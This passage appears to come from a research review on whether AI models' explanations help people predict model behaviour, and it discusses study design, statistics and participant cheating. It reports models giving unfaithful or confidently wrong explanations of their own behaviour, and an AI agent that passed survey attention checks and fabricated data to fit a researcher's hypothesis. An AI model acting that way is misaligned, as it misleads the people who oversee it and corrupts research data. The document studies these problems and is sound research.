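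Unhelpful explanations made little difference to the simulators' scores. In a test with short biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the "dentist" category with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another gave "Professor" and "Scholarship" as signs that someone was not a dentist. Simulators averaged 71.2% with either method. Telling them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most with categories that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators could not easily solve the task without them.

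The small gains could also mean that the explanations contained little useful information, and Poché and colleagues accept that their results don't prove the simulators ignored the explanations. Hiding the category names stops simulators from simply classifying the texts, but it favours explanations that reveal the names, as the sham explanation described earlier showed. Removing the names from the explanations would not fully solve this problem, because synonyms can reveal them too.

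Besides the sham baseline, Poché and colleagues recommend testing more of the classifier's errors and choosing tasks that simulators can't already solve. They also advise researchers to use several capable simulators, report each one's results separately, and repeat the test often enough to measure small effects. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Larger simulators might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task without explanations.

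Hase and Potts prevent truth-guessing in another way, by keeping only follow-up questions that the simulator and the model answer differently. A simulator that gives its own answer will then mispredict the model's. The set of questions therefore depends on the simulator, and a question that is hard for one simulator may be easy for another or for a person.

### Which explanations help a simulator

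In their second 2026 paper, Hong and Roth compared several kinds of explanation on 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. The models they explained were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the simulator was GPT-5-mini. Some explanations came from the models themselves, and others came from an attribution method, which changes parts of the passage to find which ones most affect the answer. The table gives the range of gains across the three models.

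| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (points) |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution result reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words only | −1.1 to +0.6 |

The reworded version read more smoothly than the fixed templates used for the other attribution results, but it helped much less than quoting the most influential sentence. A single word was nearly useless because it gave the simulator too little context.

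Chain-of-thought did best, but in the transfer test described earlier, most of its benefit carried over to predicting other models. One of Hong and Roth's examples suggests why. The follow-up question was when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. Without an explanation, the simulator predicted that the model would answer 1890. The model's reasoning was that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. Given this reasoning, the simulator correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The same information would help someone predict any model that reads the passage carefully.

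The paper also describes a "teacher–student" test without human participants. The students are small language models trained to copy another model's answers, and some were also trained on its explanations. Chain-of-thought helped in this test too, but the benefits of the attribution explanations mostly did not carry over. Hong and Roth leave open how closely any of these results match what people would do.

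### The case for explanations

The best evidence that explanations help simulators comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Its 18 models made predictions from short descriptions, such as whether an employee with a certain job, salary and commute would soon leave the company. Simulators predicted each model's answer to a follow-up question, with and without seeing its explanation of the first answer. The follow-up question usually described another real case that differed from the first in at most two details.

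Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The researchers also divide each gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, a normalised gain of about 35% (9.55/27.5). Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Variation in the models' answers accounted for only part of the remaining errors. For Qwen3-32B, the explanations gave a normalised gain of 36%, while always predicting the model's most likely answer would have given 78%.

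Explanations helped on average, but some led every simulator to the wrong prediction. Their share ranged from 6% to 15% across the ten models for which the paper lists it. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive into four men rather than swerve into four women, explaining that it would not take active measures. It swerved when the men and women were swapped. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, where those from every Gemma 3 model made predictions of that model's choices less accurate.

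The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations worked only slightly better. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families. As in Hong and Roth's transfer test, most of the benefit did not depend on which model had written the explanation. The results of the two studies differ on format, however. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanations given to users helped more than the raw chain-of-thought, which was about five times as long.

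Hase and Potts show that training can make a model's reasoning more useful to a simulator, at least in a special case. They planted cues in questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and had the simulator predict what the model would answer without the cue. Training added about 35 points to a score that balances hits against false alarms. On one set of logic questions, the simulator detected 87% of cue-driven answers after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%.

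On ordinary follow-up questions, accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, this was because training had made the model's answers more consistent, since a simulator that never saw the reasoning improved too. Cues that argued against an answer also remained a problem, and the score on them rose only from 53% to 57%.

### Weak and strong simulators

Explanations tend to help weak simulators most. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, and the stronger Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. Part of the benefit came from fewer wrong predictions that the model's answer would change. When the answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B predicted a change 39% of the time without explanations and 20% with them. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 17% and 12%.

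These simulators needed to expect fewer changes in the model's answers, whereas explanations mostly led Hong and Roth's judges to expect more. If an explanation mainly indicates that the model will repeat its answer, people who already expect this would gain less from it than Qwen3-32B did.

Explanations can also make strong simulators worse. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviour in real conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a piece of code could produce. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after an AI agent renamed two of the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Simulators had to predict whether an edit like this would change the model's behaviour.

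The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to explain their own behaviour, using the findings of thousands of such investigations. Five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then made predictions with and without the explanations. Before training, the explanations did not help. Afterwards, they helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest less accurate. The trained models confidently named specific causes that were often wrong, which misled simulators that could already predict well from the conversation alone.

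Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* because the tasks differ. A model that classifies an employee from a short list of facts has few possible reasons to give, while an odd response in a long conversation could have many causes. They also found no sign of special self-knowledge. When they trained two models on the same evidence about one of them, that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model predicted it.

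Neither study tested people, so it is unclear whether people would respond more like the weak simulators or the strong ones. The same explanation might help someone who struggles to follow a conversation but mislead an experienced user, and an average over simulators would not show either effect.

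## Planning, analysing and reporting a study

To test whether a model's explanations help people predict its behaviour, a researcher has to choose the people, the model, the questions and what to compare the explanations with. For example, a study could test whether adults who use chatbots every week predict a model's usual answer to a follow-up question more accurately when they see the model's starter answer and its post-hoc explanation of that answer than when they see the starter answer alone.

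### Groups, questions and model settings

A simple design assigns participants at random to three groups. Everyone sees the starter question, the model's answer and the follow-up question. One group sees nothing else, the second also sees the model's own explanation, and the third instead sees an explanation that a different model wrote for the same answer. The main result is the difference in accuracy between people who saw the model's own explanations and those who saw none. The third group's accuracy shows how much of that difference comes from facts about the topic. Each participant takes the test only once, so improvement from practice can't be mistaken for a benefit of the explanations.

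A researcher could, for example, prepare 100 follow-up questions and give each participant a random 25 in random order, which spreads the effects of practice and tiredness evenly across the questions. Each follow-up question should have its own starter question. Hong and Roth used seven follow-up questions per starter question, and a participant who sees two of the seven may pick up hints from one about the other. The questions should be balanced so that participants would score 50% if they always predicted that the model would answer correctly, and also 50% if they always predicted that it would repeat its starter answer. No explanation should give away the answer to the follow-up question.

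Models can change during a study. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) examined AI use among survey participants, and every major provider released new models between its data collection and the end of its analysis. Researchers should therefore choose a fixed model version, collect all its answers before recruiting anyone, and show every participant the same stored text. They should also record the date, the system prompt, the randomness setting, any limit on reasoning, and any tools the model could use, such as web search.

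The researcher also has to decide how many times to run each question. If a model answers "yes" 80% of the time, ten runs estimate that share to within about 25 percentage points, and 100 runs to within about 8. Fewer runs are enough to filter out questions the model answers inconsistently. If a study keeps only questions that get the same answer in at least 18 of 20 runs, a question with a 70/30 split has about a 4% chance of being kept. The results then apply only to questions the model answers consistently.

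### How many judgements

The calculations that follow use the accuracies of Hong and Roth's volunteers, 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, but are not from their paper. With 100 judgements for each of the seven question types in each phase, there are 700 per phase. If all of them were independent, the standard error of the gain would be

√(0.614 × 0.386/700 + 0.634 × 0.366/700) = 0.026.

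The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, either side of the estimate, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7.

Power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant effect if the effect is real. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, each condition needs

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

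independent judgements, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. Starting from 61.4%, a study needs roughly 9,200 judgements per condition to detect a two-point gain and about 350 to detect a ten-point gain. With 700, it would detect a true two-point gain only about one time in eight. Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample limits power for small effects.

Small gains are also expensive to detect. At one minute per judgement and $15 an hour, two groups of 9,200 judgements would cost about $4,600. Researchers should decide in advance what gain would matter in practice, because a study that can only detect gains of ten points or more provides little evidence about a gain of two.

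#### Repeated judgements

These figures assume that every judgement is independent, but judgements by the same person are not. Some people are better at the task than others, so a person's tenth judgement adds less information than a first judgement by someone new. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation *ρ*, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people. If each person makes *m* judgements, the variance of a group's average grows by the design effect:

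design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

If Hong and Roth's 28 volunteers shared the 700 judgements equally, each made 25 per phase. The table shows what that would mean for a study that compares separate groups.

| *ρ* | Design effect | Independent judgements that 700 are worth | People per group to detect a ten-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 700 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 1.24 | 565 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 318 | 31 |
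| 0.10 | 3.4 | 206 | 48 |

When *ρ* is 0.05, 84 people who make five judgements each give about as much information as 31 people who make 25 each. But all 84 have to read the instructions, so the total cost may be similar.

The design effect doesn't apply in this form to a before-and-after study like Hong and Roth's. A skilled volunteer scores well in both phases, so differences in skill largely cancel out when the gain is calculated. The relevant quantity is how much the gain varies between people, which depends on whether explanations help some and mislead others.

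Judgements about the same question are related too, because an explanation may help people answer one follow-up question and mislead them about another. If the gain has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, this variation alone gives the average gain over *J* questions a standard error of 20/√*J* points, however many people take part. That is 4 points for 25 questions and 2 points for 100.

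With 100 questions and a *ρ* of 0.05, this raises the number of people needed to detect a ten-point gain from 31 to about 45 per group. No number of people would give 80% power to detect a five-point gain, because that requires a standard error below 1.8 points and the questions alone contribute 2. With 300 questions, about 220 people per group would be enough. The 20-point figure and the value of *ρ* are assumptions, and a pilot study should replace them with estimates. Researchers drawing conclusions only about those 100 questions can ignore this source of error.

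In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), 47 participants each rated the answers of 10 models to 62 questions. This took each participant about 60 hours and produced 29,140 ratings in total. If *ρ* were 0.05, that raw count would be misleading, because the overall average would be only about as precise as one from 910 independent ratings. Comparisons between the models are more precise than that because every participant rated every model.

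#### A model for the analysis

A mixed-effects model estimates the effect of the explanations while allowing for differences between people and between questions. Let *pᵢⱼ* be the probability that person *i* correctly predicts the answer to question *j*, and let *Eᵢ* be 1 if that person saw the model's explanations and 0 if they saw none. Then

log[*pᵢⱼ*/(1 − *pᵢⱼ*)] = *β*₀ + *β*₁*Eᵢ* + *uᵢ* + *vⱼ* + *wⱼEᵢ*.

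The left side is the log-odds of a correct prediction, which keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. *β*₀ sets the accuracy without explanations, and *β*₁ is the average effect of explanations. The other terms describe departures from the average in a person's skill (*uᵢ*), how easy a question is (*vⱼ*) and how much its explanation helps (*wⱼ*). The model treats each as a random draw from a normal distribution centred on zero.

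A *β*₁ of 0.45 would raise accuracy from 61.4% to about 71% for an average person and question. Few readers think in log-odds, so the researcher should convert the result to percentage points and give its interval. The statistical model also needs separate versions of the two *Eᵢ* terms for the group that saw another AI model's explanations, and a term for the starter question if several follow-up questions share one.

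Hase and Bansal calculated confidence intervals with the block bootstrap. They repeatedly resampled people and questions from their data, recalculated the gain each time, and used the spread of the results to set the interval. This method requires fewer assumptions than a mixed-effects model but needs a reasonable number of people. Their ten conditions averaged about four tests each, and with so few, the method tends to make intervals too narrow.

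### Participants

A study's participants should match the people its conclusion is about. The undergraduates in Hase and Bansal's study needed some training in computing or statistics because the explanations used ideas such as conditional probability, so the results may not hold for people without that training.

A screening test should come before random assignment and check that participants understand they are predicting the model. Hase and Bansal had to test students after assignment, because the test covered the explanation method each student had been assigned. Only two students failed, but in a larger study a confusing explanation could cause more people to fail, leaving an unusually able group.

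Pay should cover the time the task actually takes. Hase and Bansal paid $15 an hour, as did Xu and Malkin for their survey. Vafa and colleagues paid $2.50 for a survey with a median time of 12 minutes, or $12.50 an hour, and required participants to pass two comprehension checks. At $15 an hour, three groups of 45 people who each spend 35 minutes would cost about $1,200 before platform fees. A bonus for correct predictions encourages effort but also gives people a reason to look for the answers elsewhere. If the bonus depends on confidence, it should be calculated with a proper scoring rule.

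#### Defining expertise

A study should separately measure daily chatbot use, technical training and experience with the particular model. Hong and Roth asked about familiarity with language models on a five-point scale, and asked separately about explainable AI. Of their 28 volunteers, 18 chose the highest level of familiarity with language models and nobody chose the two lowest, so the scale couldn't have separated novices from regular users. More specific questions would help, such as "On how many of the past seven days did you use this model?" or "Have you ever trained or tested a language model for work?"

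Knowledge of the subject is a separate factor. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of scientific experiments, matched each human expert to questions in their own field and reported their degrees and specialities. In a prediction study, the researcher can also ask participants at the end what they think the right answers are. This would show how much of their accuracy could come from predicting that the model will give the answer they believe is right.

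Studies of lay people also need to define their sample. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) excluded AI professionals and described its 193 participants as a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach. It makes no claims about differences in age, education or culture. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, researchers should report the number of people in any human comparison group, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and what resources they could use.

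### Answers written by AI

Participants in a prediction study can cheat by asking the model the follow-up question themselves, or by having another chatbot make the prediction or write the justification. If cheaters' predictions are equally accurate with and without an explanation, cheating shrinks the measured gain from explanations. When a share *c* of each group cheats in this way, a true gain *g* is measured as (1 − *c*)*g*, and the study needs about 1/(1 − *c*)² times as many participants. That is about 2% more participants if 1% cheat and 21% more if 9% do.

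*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how often participants use AI to complete online studies. The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people with their records on the recruitment platform Prolific. Participants used ChatGPT for 1% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, and 5% of the people accounted for 64% of those cases. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises the 1% figure, but most also used other AI services, and the figure leaves out any use of those.

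A long prediction study with written justifications could have a higher-than-average rate of AI use, because participants used AI more often in longer and better-paid studies. Yes/no predictions are also at risk, since participants used AI for choices, ratings or exact answers in about half of the affected submissions.

Individual studies have found much higher rates. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, compared keystrokes with finished answers for 928 people on Prolific in 2025. About 9% had submitted text they could not have typed themselves. Their simulations suggest that this much undetected cheating can shrink effects by 10% and increase the required sample by up to 30%. Xu and Malkin's 2025 survey, with about 50 people on each platform, found rates of 8% on Prolific and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. These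 figures are estimates because they include people who admitted using AI and people who showed suspicious patterns of copying and pasting.

#### Autonomous agents

An AI agent can also complete an entire survey with no human involved. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks and gave answers consistent with an invented life story. It could infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce data to support it. In a study of explanations, such agents could produce a gain that no human participant showed.

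Westwood's experiment shows what an agent can do but doesn't measure how many agents are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reply to Westwood* that an agent would also have to build up a credible account on a platform that monitors unusual behaviour. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction between capability and prevalence still holds.

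Estimates conflict on how many AI agents are answering online surveys. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 people through ten platforms. Their detector flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on the other platforms, and the flagged responses looked more like the work of old-fashioned bots than of AI agents. Prolific funded the study and built the detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports Westwood's objection that outsiders cannot check the detector.

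*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed online may have been careless people rather than AI agents, since people may pay more attention when tested in person. Both studies found large differences between platforms, so the choice of platform matters whichever estimate is more accurate. Gordon and colleagues also found that differences in the quality of human answers were several times larger than the effect of AI.

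#### Defences and their limits

Testing people in a supervised room is the safest option, though it limits the sample. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, rates supervised and identity-checked studies as lower-risk and tasks with a lot of writing as the most exposed. Online, each defence catches only some of the cheating:

- **Asking people not to use AI** costs nothing. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they asked, compared with 4 of 50 they didn't ask, a difference that could easily be chance. Enforcement is weak, because Prolific workers in Sehgal and colleagues' data were paid for all 60 submissions known to have broken an explicit ban.
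- **Asking afterwards** finds little on some platforms. None of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants admitted using AI, although the question promised that the answer would not affect their pay.
- **Blocking copy and paste** can lower quality. On Mechanical Turk, it reduced suspected AI use, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.
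- **Recording keystrokes and pasted text** catches people who paste a chatbot's answer but misses those who retype it. It can also miss agents that imitate typing.
- **Checking the text** works best against careless users. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that detection software easily caught simple AI use but fell towards chance with agents playing a consistent character.

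Excluding people who finish very quickly won't solve the problem of participants using AI, because Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users were, if anything, slower than the others. Comprehension checks are still useful for catching careless participants. Only 67% of the suspected AI users passed a simple check, compared with 91% of the others, perhaps because they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves without reading properly.

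Written justifications need particular care because a chatbot asked to justify a prediction would probably quote the explanation and apply it neatly, which coders would record as criterion matching. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI answers to one open question had a median of 31 words, compared with 12 for the others, and were more similar to one another. If a study records pasted text, it should flag only text from outside the study, because participants may legitimately paste a quotation from the explanation.

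Researchers should fix the exclusion rule in advance, apply it without knowing any participant's group or accuracy, and report the results with and without the excluded participants. In prediction studies, they can also give the model a private system prompt that changes some of its answers. Asking the public version would then be a less reliable way for participants to find the answers, but the results would apply only to the modified model.

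### From predictions to decisions

Better predictions are sometimes the goal, as when someone has to approve a system based on how they expect it to behave. More often, researchers hope that better predictions will lead to better decisions, but this is not safe to assume. In Buçinca and colleagues' 2020 experiment, two types of explanation led to equally accurate predictions but not to equally good decisions when the AI was wrong.

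Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* that the test should match the intended use. A person who takes advice from an AI needs to know when that advice is doubtful, and Liao and colleagues argue that a simulation test can't measure whether an explanation conveys this. They suggest asking people to judge from the explanation whether the model's output is uncertain.

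Simulation tests are still useful because they are cheaper than realistic decision tasks and give a clear score. Hase and Bansal add that automatic tests of explanations rely on assumptions, fixed in advance, about how the model ought to behave when its input changes. In simulation tests, people can apply their own expectations to many different examples.

A formula from Vafa and colleagues shows when better predictions would change the outcome. Let *t(x, f(x))* be 1 if model *f* answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *h(x | f)* be the share of the questions people give the model that are question *x*. Then

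accuracy in use = Σ *h(x | f)* × *t(x, f(x))*.

An explanation that people read before deciding where to use the model doesn't change the model's answers, so it can affect the model's accuracy in use only by changing which questions people give it. Suppose someone gives the model a question only if they think the model has at least a 90% chance of getting it right. An explanation raises their estimate from 55% to 75% for a question the model will get right, and lowers it from 45% to 25% for one it will get wrong. Their predictions have improved, but they still won't use the model for either question, whereas a change from 88% to 92% would alter their decision.

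In the 2024 study by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that improved people's confidence judgements did not make their own final answers more accurate. Useful explanations reduced errors in the 2025 study of Social Security choices, but participants were not asked to predict a model's behaviour, so the study doesn't show that better predictions were the reason.

A researcher who wants to claim that explanations improve decisions should measure decisions. Participants could see new questions with the model's answers, with or without explanations, and earn money for correct final answers. They should not be the same people who make predictions, because a prediction task makes people study explanations more closely than usual. The researcher should report results separately for right and wrong advice, because an explanation that makes people accept all advice would improve decisions when the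 advice is right and worsen them when it is wrong. To detect a difference as large as the one Buçinca and colleagues found after wrong advice (48% versus 63% correct), each group would need about 170 independent decisions with wrong advice.

### A reporting checklist

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) provides a standard form for recording the details of experiments in which people evaluate language systems. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) selects twenty of its questions, including ones on statistical power, training, participants' backgrounds and what participants see on screen. Researchers can fill in most of the form before collecting data, and publishing those answers in advance lets readers see later changes to the plan.

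The twenty questions suit studies in which people judge a system's outputs. Prediction studies also need to report how variable the model is and how well simple strategies would score. The checklist below adds these points.

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Whether people predicted an answer, its correctness or a trait, with the exact wording | Comparing scores from different tasks |
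| Model version, dates, settings, system prompt and runs per question | Applying the results to a different model |
| How often the model gave its most common answer | Blaming people for the model's variability |
| How the questions were chosen, and the scores for truth-guessing and answer-repeating on those questions | Mistaking a simple strategy for understanding |
| Full explanations, and a check for leakage | Counting a copied answer as insight |
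| Comparison groups, random assignment and question order | Counting practice as a benefit of explanations |
| Full instructions, including sample answers | Mistaking suggested reasoning for people's own |
| Smallest gain of interest and the power calculation | Reading an inconclusive result as no effect |
| Numbers of people and questions, and judgements per person and per question | Treating related judgements as independent |
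| Recruitment, pay, screening and measures of expertise | Applying the results to the wrong people |
| Rules on AI use, checks made and number of people flagged | Counting a chatbot's predictions as human ones |
| Exclusions in each group, with results before and after | Creating a difference by removing people |
| The gain in percentage points, with an interval that allows for people and questions | Presenting chance as an effect |
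| Confidence scale, and confidence on right and wrong predictions | Mistaking higher confidence for better judgement |
| Codebook for justifications, agreement between coders and counts for each strategy | Choosing quotations that fit the result |
| Decision results, separately for right and wrong advice | Claiming better decisions from better predictions |
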